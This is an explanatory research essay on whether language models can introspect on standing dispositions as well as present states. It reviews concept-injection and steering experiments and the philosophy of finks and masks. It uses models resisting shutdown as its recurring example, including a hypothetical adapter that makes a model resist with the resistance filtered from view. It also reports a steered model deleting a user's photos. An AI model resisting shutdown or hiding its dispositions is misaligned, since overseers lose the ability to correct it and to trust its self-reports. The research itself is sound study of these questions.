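# Can language models introspect on their standing dispositions as well as their momentary states?

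## What separates a present state from a standing disposition?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked what it knows, what is on its mind or how it would act, a model usually answers fluently. But its training data include many people's descriptions of their own minds, so the answer could be imitation. Researchers who study introspection in language models try to find out when a model's statement about itself depends on the thing it describes.

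In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the idea of shutdown into the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the model reported an unexpected thought and correctly related it to shutdown. The report was true because the idea was active at that moment. The same model might also tell a user that it would comply if its operators were really about to switch it off. That answer is true if the model would comply in that situation, which does not exist now and may never arise. Nothing active in the model while it answers is enough to make the answer true.

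A *present state*, which philosophers also call an occurrent state, is what is active inside a model while it processes a given text. A *disposition* is how the model would behave if certain conditions held. The two can differ even when they concern the same subject. In the shutdown trial, the model went on to claim an emotional response to the idea, which Lindsey's experiment was not designed to check. Even if that claim were true, it would not show what the model would do if ordered to shut down.

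### Weights and activations

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights and the text it is given, so they change with the text. A present state is a feature of the activations for the text the model is reading now, while a disposition depends on what the same weights would do with other texts.

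The model computes its output through a stack of *layers*. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its own result to it, and the final version determines the probabilities of the next token. Lindsey's experiments changed the residual stream directly. To get a pattern for the idea of capital letters, Lindsey recorded the activations that a prompt in capitals produced and subtracted those that a control prompt produced. Adding the difference to the residual stream while the model answers a question about its own thoughts is called *concept injection*. A fixed direction that researchers add to shift a model's behavior is called a *steering vector*. Both methods replace h with h + αv, where h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the direction and α is the strength.

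*Fine-tuning*, by contrast, changes the weights through further training on a narrower set of examples. One form that takes less compute trains a *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) *adapter*. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. Removing the adapter restores the original model. Researchers can use fine-tuning to give a model a tendency and then ask the model about it, or to train a model to answer questions about tendencies it already has. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained several models to answer such questions, using LoRA for the open-weight model Llama 70B.

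A model's dispositions are mostly in its weights and its present states in its activations, but there are exceptions. A steering vector added to the activations for every text alters how the model would respond to any input, just as changing a constant in one of its layers would. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation, can give a model a tendency that lasts only for that conversation. Both are sources of dispositions because they determine how the model would respond to texts it has not received.

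### What it takes to have a disposition

The usual approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), identifies a disposition by a stimulus condition and a manifestation. A fragile glass shatters (the manifestation) when something strikes it (the stimulus condition), and it is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard. Most accounts add what Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the causal basis. This is the property of the glass, presumably something in its molecular structure, that would combine with the blow to cause the breaking. For a language model, the stimulus condition might be a real shutdown order, and the manifestation might be compliance or an attempt to prevent the shutdown. The causal basis would lie mostly in the weights.

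A language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same trigger can produce different behaviour on different runs, whereas a glass more or less either breaks or doesn't. A disposition of this sort is better written as a probability, p(b | c), the chance of behaviour b in condition c, and is usually called a *propensity*. If p(resist | shutdown order) is 0.03, the model resists about three shutdown orders in a hundred.

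The word is also used more loosely in AI evaluation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies it to systematic tendencies such as biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits, and distinguishes these from capabilities, which are what a system can do at all. One test item for risk aversion offers a sure $10, an even chance of $30 or a one per cent chance of $500. Very reckless and overcautious models both do badly on it, so the ideal range is in the middle of the scale. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to further traits and estimates a single number for each model's position on a trait. That number summarises behaviour across many conditions, whereas p(b | c) is the probability of a behaviour in one condition. A model could score as cautious overall and still be very likely to act recklessly in one rare condition, which matters for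 shutdown.

The simple conditional analysis of dispositions is false, and the counterexamples to it also apply to language models. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

One kind of counterexample is the *fink*, in which the trigger condition itself removes the disposition. Lewis credits the discovery to C. B. Martin and gives the case of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass unchanged but is resolved to cast a spell that toughens it the instant anything strikes it, so it would not break if struck. Yet it is a perfect duplicate of other, fragile glasses from the same production line, and Lewis holds that duplicates under the same laws of nature share their dispositions. The glass is therefore fragile even though the conditional is false.

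With a *mask*, the disposition stays in place but something else stops it from manifesting. *How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston, 1992) describes a fragile glass cup that survives being struck because packing inside stops it from deforming. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) makes the same point with an antidote that changes the body but leaves the poison as deadly as before. Lewis proposes that a thing has the disposition if it has some property that would, if the thing kept it for long enough after the trigger, join with the trigger to cause the manifestation. This repair to the analysis handles the sorcerer's fink but does not obviously handle the packing, since the cup keeps its structure throughout and still fails to break. There are also mimics, where the conditional is true but the disposition is missing. Johnston's example is a sturdy gold chalice that an angel has decided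 to shatter if anyone drops it.

Software can reproduce the same cases. Suppose a LoRA adapter makes a model resist shutdown orders. If the program running the model unloads the adapter as soon as an order arrives, the resistance is finkish. If the adapter stays loaded but a filter deletes every message in which the model resists, the resistance is masked. In both cases the model is disposed to resist before an order arrives, but no order would ever produce visible resistance. The self-reports "I am disposed to resist" and "you would see no resistance" would therefore both be correct. Anyone who checks a model's self-description by staging the trigger is testing the conditional, and may mark a correct description of the disposition as wrong.

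Interference that comes from inside the object is harder to classify. Bird imagines an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug at the first provocation, his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue instead, it is closer to masked. Some philosophers deny that a thing's own nature can fink or mask its dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Choi's argument that a glass is not fragile if its own make-up would remove its brittle structure when struck, along with half a dozen published criticisms of that view. The same dispute arises for a model whose later safety training always suppresses a tendency from early training. The dispute hardly matters for predicting how the current model will act, because p(b | c) is close to zero either way. It matters more to someone who plans to fine-tune the model again and may undo that suppression.

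Manley and Wasserman's account, which the encyclopedia also covers, comes closest to the propensity form. On their view, a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the fully specific scenarios that fall under C. This allows for degrees, and it handles finks and masks, since a fragile glass breaks in plenty of scenarios where no sorcerer is watching. The standing objection is that nobody knows how to weigh the scenarios. This is a serious problem for "a real shutdown", which could mean closing a chat window, halting an agent halfway through a week's work, or retiring a model for good, and p(b | c) may differ greatly between them. A model's report that it would comply "if shut down" is therefore too imprecise to check unless it specifies the kind of shutdown.

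### Lindsey's four criteria

What would a report have to be like to count as introspection? Lindsey answers for internal states with four criteria.

*Accuracy* means that the description must be true. Models fail this criterion when they claim knowledge they lack or misdescribe how they carried out a calculation. *Grounding* means that the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it learned to say so in training and has not inspected its own architecture.

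Lindsey uses *internality* to mean that this causal influence must not pass through the model's own output. A model influenced by a steering vector may write several sentences about the sea and then remark that it seems obsessed with the sea, which anyone reading the transcript could also have said.

The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the most demanding. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love". The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model had not represented its own state before the word appeared. Lindsey therefore requires an internal representation of the state *as* a state, something like "a thought about love", before or during the report. Lindsey concedes that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of such representations.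 The evidence comes from asking the model whether it notices an injected thought at all, because an urge to say a particular word does not by itself produce a "yes".

The criteria can also be applied to dispositions, with some changes. Checking accuracy requires putting the model in condition c many times and comparing the frequency of b with what the model said, which is impossible if nobody can bring c about. Testing grounding requires changing the disposition, for instance by fine-tuning, and seeing whether the answer to the same question changes with it. Internality rules out a model that learns about its habits from its own transcripts. The fourth criterion is awkward to apply because a model asked which of two bets it would take may correctly answer "the safe one" merely because the description of the bets evokes that choice, without representing any tendency to choose safely.

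### Which definitions let dispositions in

Researchers do not agree on what introspection is, and the rival definitions differ on whether a disposition is a possible object of it.

*What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023) defines introspection as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behaviour. Current states include both passing ones, such as perceptions and emotions, and persisting ones that are not active at the time, such as long-term memories and standing beliefs and desires. So a model's standing desire to keep running, if it has one, would count as current. A bare propensity to produce certain text after a certain trigger would not, unless one is willing to call it a mental state. The definition also covers working out one's own mental states with the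 same rough psychology that one applies to other people, provided that the result is available to guide what one does next.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose what they call a lightweight definition of introspection: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state *or mechanism* through a causal process that links the two. The words "or mechanism" extend the definition to whatever underlies a disposition, and their main example is arguably such a case. They asked Google's Gemini model whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is, was high or low. Temperature is fixed for the conversation and makes some kinds of output more likely than others. Gemini had no direct reading of the setting and had to infer it from the style of its own text.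 Comșa and Shanahan accept a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection. They reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times.

The temperature case fails Lindsey's criteria because the causal path from temperature to report runs through the output. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever has not introspected. When they repeated the temperature task with four newer models, the models almost always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. Models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. Song and colleagues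 therefore require *privileged access*. They count a process as introspective if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, apply the same idea to experiments, requiring that a test of introspection not be solvable from cues in the input.

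Song and colleagues write of "internal states", but they evidently do not mean to exclude dispositions, since they cite the work of Binder and colleagues on hypothetical behaviour as evidence of privileged access. However, their definition also considers how much computation an outsider would need, which rules out some self-prediction. An outsider who wants to know how a model answers a certain prompt can simply give it the prompt, which takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict its answer. A model that predicts its answer by silently working through the prompt does no better than this outsider, so by the letter of the definition it does not introspect. The outsider loses this option only when the behaviour is triggered by something that nobody can easily stage.

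Binder and colleagues count dispositions as something a model can introspect on. They define introspection as access to facts about oneself that one could not derive from one's training data, and the facts they study all have the form "given this prompt, my answer would have such and such a property". In practice, a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. This requirement excludes some dispositions. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" describes a standing property, but it is probably not introspective if training contained plenty of negative feedback on the model's sums, because another model could have drawn the same conclusion from that feedback. Likewise, a model cannot introspect in this sense on a tendency that is obvious from its fine-tuning examples, even if it knows the tendency directly.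 *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes dispositions central by defining introspection as reasoning, inside the network, over the model's own policy, which is the rule that assigns a probability p(b | c) to every action b in every situation c.

The definitions that include the word "subject" exclude much more. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that no current language model introspects on anything, because introspection requires a persisting subject that has the states in question, and language models lack the psychological continuity to be one. This is an objection to calling a model's self-reports introspection, not to saying that models have dispositions. A disposition only has to belong to something that lasts, as fragility belongs to a glass, and a model's weights last.

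Lindsey proposes reserving "introspection" for a model's access to its internal states, and calling knowledge of the form "if I were in situation X, I would do Y" self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation. Lindsey allows that using "introspection" for both is not unreasonable.

Using separate words for detecting a present state and reporting a standing disposition affects how people read the evidence, but it doesn't change the facts about any model. If a model's answers about shutdown would stay the same after its behaviour under shutdown had changed, they are ungrounded whatever we call the ability. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in about a fifth of trials at the best settings. On self-prediction, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a positive result from Binder and colleagues alongside a negative one and calls the evidence for privileged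 access mixed. If one word covered both abilities, readers could easily take success at noticing an injected concept as a reason to believe a model's account of what it would do. Separate words make it clear that this inference needs its own argument.

Reports about present states and reports about standing dispositions may come from the same mechanism, which a strict division between them can obscure. In work that Lindsey discusses, other researchers used a steering vector to make a model favour risky choices, and the model could then describe itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey takes this as a sign that awareness of such a tendency rests at least partly on an introspective mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. If so, a model might know one of its dispositions through a present state. Lindsey leaves open whether concept injection would work with representations of behavioural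 propensities or preferences in place of words like "dust" and "poetry".

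## What have models been shown to report about their present states?

Most of the evidence about reports of present states comes from concept injection, in which an experimenter adds a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations. Experimenters use this method because it tells them what an accurate report would be, whereas nobody can verify a model's description of its thoughts in ordinary conversation.

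### The injected-thought experiment

Lindsey took 50 random words and made a vector for each. For "bread", this meant giving the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recording the residual stream at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average of the same recordings for other words removed whatever all such prompts have in common:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

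In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at a single layer, from the line break before "Trial 1" to the end of the reply. The prompt was the same on both kinds of trial, so the model could not use its text to tell whether a thought had been injected.

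Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply passed only if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept and claimed detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition applies Lindsey's internality criterion. With the vector for "amphitheaters" injected in a late layer, Opus 4.1 gave a reply that fails because it denied detecting anything and described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters" before reporting an injected thought about amphitheaters.

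Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models mostly did worse. Without an injection, the production models (those Anthropic had released to the public) made no false claims in 100 control trials. Base models, which have no training as assistants, often claimed to detect thoughts that were not there, and none did better than chance overall.

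The method works only within a narrow range of injection strengths. Models usually fail to report weak injections, while strong ones dominate the reply, so a model injected with "vegetables" may say that fruits and vegetables are good for it. At intermediate strengths, the concept sometimes affects the model's wording even though the model doesn't report it. When injected with "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

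Lindsey also injected random vectors, which have no known meaning. Opus 4.1 noticed none of these until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment, and then it noticed only 9%. The model is therefore more sensitive to some vectors than to others of the same size. At strength 4, it noticed reversed concept vectors about as often as ordinary ones, although the words it claimed to notice, such as "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

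To test whether the vector just makes the model hallucinate the word in its input, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asked the model either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models could do both well above chance, so the injected concept had not overwritten the text.

### A general push towards "yes"

To check whether these results arose only because injection makes a model more inclined to say yes to anything, Lindsey put the same vectors into unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. The rate of "yes" did not rise. The model also still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector only made the model more inclined to talk about bread, and that it claimed to detect a thought as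 a way to bring bread up.

Results from other models are messier. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, describe a test by Godet in which steering Mistral 22B pushed it towards "yes" about as much on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on the open-weight models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found no false positives without injection and little bias on plain factual questions, but a good deal on questions worded like the injection prompt. At many layers, a steered Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had.

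Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where questions about the model itself had a clear advantage. Even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injections into itself, so the bias doesn't explain all of those reports. But a raw detection rate from this kind of prompt probably overstates the ability, and the cow question gives some idea of how much.

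The bias also fails to explain which concepts a model detects. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B and tested the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. In 23% of pairs, both triggered detection. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed along a single "yes" direction, at most one could have done so, because the two differences are opposites. They also found the direction that best separated detected from undetected concepts on average. Replacing detected concepts' component along that direction with an undetected concept's reduced detection from 66% to 39%. Replacing everything except that component reduced it to 44%, so a good part of the signal lies outside that direction.

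A cleaner solution is to ask a question that cannot be answered with "yes". *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt containing ten labelled tokens. The experimenters inject a concept at one token or at none, and the model must answer with that token's label or "none". They score only the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so the model has no output of its own to read and no second model has to judge the reply. Chance is 10%. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Qwen3 4B found the right position in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. When the experimenters injected random directions of the same size instead, accuracy was below chance.

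These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The models also use the answer "none" erratically. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials where that was correct. Still, a tendency to agree cannot explain how a model locates the disturbance at position 6.

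### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lindsey's grading rule requires a model to both detect an injection and identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored the two separately and found a large gap. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect between 4% and 54% of injections but correctly named between 1% and 14%. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, though it made up a smaller share.

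The wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the experimenters had injected. If the model could partly read the concept, one would expect near misses instead, such as "cake" for "bread". Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones, which appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. When the injection was at layer 35, correct guesses came as late as 43 words in. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the mechanism is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. On their account, correct guesses occur because the vector is still pushing the model's words toward the injected concept.

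Two further experiments support them. The first put the injected word into the conversation in advance by changing the model's opening acknowledgement from "Ok." to "Bread." This produced no false positives and raised correct identification by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11. The second stopped steering at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections in the middle and later layers. Macar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma detects injections best when they are in the middle layers and names the concept best when they are towards the end of the network.

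This limits what a successful report shows. In "I detect an injected thought about bread", the only self-knowledge may be that something has changed, and "bread" may be a word the model would have been likely to produce anyway.

### Detection beneath a "no"

A model that denies detecting an injected concept may still hold information about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a vector to steer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept during a first, fixed exchange. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. Steering had ended, and the earlier text was the same with or without it, so any trace of the concept had to come from the KV cache, where a transformer stores some of its results for earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones.

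At first, the probability of "yes" was barely higher after an injection (0.3%) than without one (0.2%). But when the researchers used the *logit lens*, which translates the activity of intermediate layers into word probabilities, they found a strong "yes" in the later layers that faded in the last two or three. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how earlier states remain available to a transformer and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without one.

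If the document arguing for AI introspection had just coaxed the model into claiming it, both figures would have risen, because the document was in the prompt either way. Answers to control questions shifted by less than 0.2 points when the correct answer was obvious, but by up to 26 points on questions that people commonly get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection may therefore also change the model's answers where it is already unsure. The document doesn't help every model, and it cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

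Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, and read the answer from its late layers. Under the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The answer was almost always right when the concept was programming, and never right when it was cats or bread. This looks like evidence against a content-agnostic mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald reply that it shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

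Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B's answer changes from "no" to "yes" after an injection. They broke the activity of the model's layers into features, patterns that tend to respond to something recognisable. Some late features, which they call *gates*, promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Just after the point of injection, a very large number of *evidence carriers* each respond weakly to disturbances in particular directions, and together they reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their activity without an injection, the detection rate fell from about 40% to 10%.

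The gates work much less clearly in the base model, so later training seems to develop them. Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, to find when the ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, it still often reported an injection when there was none. It first distinguished injected trials from clean ones after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs didn't have to be about introspection, and training on any single subject area produced some of the ability.

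Training can also hide how much a model can detect about its own activity. Assistants learn to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusal, detection rose from 11% to 64%, but the model gave false positives in 7% of clean trials. Training a single constant vector to encourage accurate reports raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, and produced no false positives. The 20% detection rate for Opus 4.1 is therefore a poor measure of how much information a model has about its own activity, because it also depends on how willing training has made the model to report that information.

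In their ten-position task, Zou and colleagues found a similar division of roles among *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token position to another. A group of 32 middle-layer *gate heads* influences whether the model reports any position at all, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer help select which one. The researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models named the injection position used for the router heads' output in about 38% to 40% of trials, and the one used for the gate heads' output in 3% to 5%.

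Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered for detection in Gemma, and attributed detection mainly to the layers that process each position separately. The tasks may account for the difference, since a model must move information between positions to report *where* a disturbance is. These studies make it hard to maintain that the reports only imitate human talk about thoughts, because researchers can switch the reports on and off by changing the components that carry the signal.

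### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

Lindsey guesses that some circuit may detect when activations differ from what would be expected in context. Singh and colleagues object that a model that only detects irregularities might not treat its internal states as any different from its input.

Singh and colleagues also test what they call a gaslight condition, in which they leave the activations alone and write instructions such as "You are obsessed with X" into the prompt. Given a choice between an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often called these trials injections. This alone is only weak evidence against introspection, because the models could not answer that the text had been manipulated. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version that added this option. Llama's answers were close to chance and leaned towards "hidden intervention". Gemma mostly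 chose "no intervention" and could not distinguish the two kinds of manipulation either.

So these models cannot identify where an anomaly comes from. But the signal they use to detect injections must be internal, since the prompt on those trials contains nothing unusual.

Singh and colleagues also make an argument that would apply even if the results were better. Every task a language model performs uses its hidden states, including labeling a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. They reserve the word, in its strong sense, for a second-order process, which is about another of the system's computations and can fail independently of it. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internally caused change is introspective access, provided that the report is grounded, internal and not a mere translation of the change into words. The ten-position task does well by that standard,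 because an injected vector for "bread" contains no hint of the answer "6". The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call introspection, and it matters less here than what an anomaly detector could be used for.

Cues in the input are a more serious problem for experiments that ask models to classify sentences by their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two classes according to a model's activations, showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label new ones. Models could do this, but they may have relied on the input rather than monitoring their own activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did about as well using only the representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them. In a version where the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than if they had always guessed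 the more common label. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays fixed while the internal state changes.

### Disowning a word

The result that comes closest to showing knowledge of an intention is from an experiment whose prompts don't mention injected thoughts. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with a random word such as "bread", a practice known as *prefilling*. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

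They could have worked this out in two ways. A model might reread the sentence and judge that "bread" is an unlikely response to it, as any reader could. Or it might consult what it had computed at the time, including its prediction of what it was about to say. To find out which, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations over the original sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word much less often and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" later, during the question about the prefilled word. The model was therefore checking the word against a record of its earlier activity.

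This worked best at a layer a little over halfway through the network, whereas the injected-thought experiment worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes the difference as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for different tasks rather than one general faculty.

It is fair to call this knowledge of an intention, if an intention is the model's prediction of its own next word. But that prediction is already stored as activity at earlier tokens when the question arrives. A model asked what it would say to a sentence it has not yet seen has no such stored prediction to draw on. The experiment separates these two kinds of fact, because the injection changed the stored activity but not the model's weights, and so not its ordinary response to the sentence. The model's answer changed with the stored activity.

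### Moods and pain

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, studied states that arise by themselves in conversation, rather than artificially injected thoughts. They had small open-weight models chat with a simulated user about everyday subjects such as meal planning, in 40 conversations of ten turns each. After each turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was, each from 0 to 9. They compared each rating with a *probe*, a measurement of how far the model's activations on its previous reply pointed from, for example, "sad" towards "happy".

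Taken at face value, the ratings were nearly useless, because the model kept giving the same one or two numbers. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities behind the answer. If P(i) is the probability of the digit i, the expected rating is

E = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9)

The expected rating can move from 6.8 to 7.1 while the printed answer stays at 7. In Llama 3.2 3B, the expected ratings correlated with the probe's readings, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76 for the four states, and followed changes in those readings over the conversation. The agreement was closer in Llama 3.1 8B for some states.

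Such a correlation could come from the text, which anyone can read, since a cheerful conversation might raise both the probe's reading and the model's rating. But Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models along the probe's direction, and the ratings moved as expected. This shows that the rating is grounded in the internal state. It is weaker evidence that the model represents its mood *as* a mood, because a vector that tilts a model towards happy words might well tilt it towards high numbers when the question is about happiness.

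A study of pain, a more troubling state, had very different results. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a direction in the activations of open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this direction to Llama and Qwen models while they did a neutral task. In a new turn, Ferrara then asked the models whether anything had changed and offered them a choice between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing.

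The important comparison was a text-only condition, in which the vector was removed but the model saw the same transcript, including the answer it had written under steering. If the model names pain equally often without the vector, it is only reading its own words. Other trials used no vector at all, or random vectors that disturbed the output as much as the pain vector did.

The models almost never reported the pain. Ferrara collected 52,920 reports from the models with seven and eight billion parameters and divided the emotional reports into 108 conditions. In 106 of them, the model never named the injected emotion with the vector present when it failed to name it from the text alone. Qwen2.5 32B named the pain in none of 2,880 steered trials.

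Even when Ferrara left the vector on throughout the question and the answer, at about the strength used in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a much higher strength, Llama named it in 38% of trials, but with the same steering it also found pain in 38% of neutral passages written by someone else. This means the vector was biasing the model's judgments in general, not just its reports about itself.

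The information was still present just before the report, when a probe on the activations could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. After Ferrara trained a LoRA adapter on the task, models reported the state correctly every time on new tasks, although the transcripts they saw were identical in all conditions. But a model with an adapter trained on six states almost never named five others correctly, and usually described sadness as pain.

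The state also affected the models' behavior. When Qwen2.5 32B could press either a button that deletes the user's photographs or one that turns on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector and in 16% to 29% under the sadness vector. In a related button task, reapplying the vector when asking for the report made the smaller Qwen model less likely to mention pain than giving it the transcript alone.

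"Pain" is a doubtful name for this state. When Ferrara had a steered Llama complete the phrase "I feel", it described itself as guilty or stupid and never mentioned hurting. But a poor label does not explain why the models failed to report the state, because they mostly reported that nothing had changed. A trained habit of denying feelings does not explain it either. Tagliabue and colleagues had released an adapter that removes this habit. With it, one Qwen model gave the same answer in at least 90% of trials under one wording, reporting a pattern with no emotional character even when there was no vector. In Gemma, by contrast, removing refusal led to mostly accurate detections.

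Some other states (joy, calm, music and the ocean) slightly raised the probability of their own labels in the Qwen models, but rarely enough to change the answer. An active state can evidently be strong enough to alter a model's choices without the model reporting it.

### What kind of thing models detect

The states that models did report were active at the time, or had been active at earlier tokens whose stored results the model could still use. Apart from those behind the mood ratings, they were also unexpected in context. For example, nothing in the text gave the model a reason to represent bread. A mechanism that detects unexpected states would be of little use for reporting a disposition. If a model has always been disposed to comply with shutdown orders, that disposition is not unexpected, and it may produce no activity to detect when nobody is ordering a shutdown.

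In a variation of their experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, when they had actually steered its activations as before. Qwen reported the supposed fine-tuning about as accurately as it had reported injected thoughts. A "yes" from this model is therefore poor evidence about whether the change was in its momentary activations or in the weights that hold most of its dispositions.

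Injecting the representation of a propensity instead of a word, an extension Lindsey leaves open, would only partly narrow the gap. If it worked, it would show that a model can report such a representation once an experimenter has activated it. It would still be unclear whether a similar representation is active without injection, and whether it matches what the model would do.

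## How do people come to know what they would do?

People can report at least some of their present states. Someone who has just dropped a barbell on a toe, for example, knows that it hurts. But if people can still be badly wrong about how they would behave, then access to present states does not guarantee knowledge of dispositions. In that case, a language model that detects injected concepts may still know little about what it would do.

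Work by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt suggests that people can know their momentary thoughts without knowing their tendencies. Hurlburt asks people to describe their experience at random moments. According to Schwitzgebel's *Self-Ignorance*, a man may report angry thoughts about his children at many of these moments, yet sincerely deny that he often has them. If his momentary reports are right, he has had access to every instance of the tendency and is still wrong about it.

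Schwitzgebel doubts that people know even their present experience well. When asked to picture the front of their house, most people find it hard to say whether the chimney stays vivid while they attend to the door, or whether all the parts have a colour before they think about their colour. People who claim vivid imagery also do no better at tasks such as mental rotation than people who claim to have none. Schwitzgebel does allow that people usually know the gist of their experience, for example that they are hungry or in pain.

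People also have some idea of how they are behaving at a given moment. Sun and Vazire (2019), in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, had 248 people wear an audio recorder for a week and rate their current personality four times a day. Observers then rated the same moments from the recordings, which gave 2,938 observations. The wearers' ratings agreed with the observers' for extraversion and conscientiousness, and probably for neuroticism, but less clearly for agreeableness. This agreement need not come from introspection, since talkative people can hear themselves talking.

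### Watching oneself

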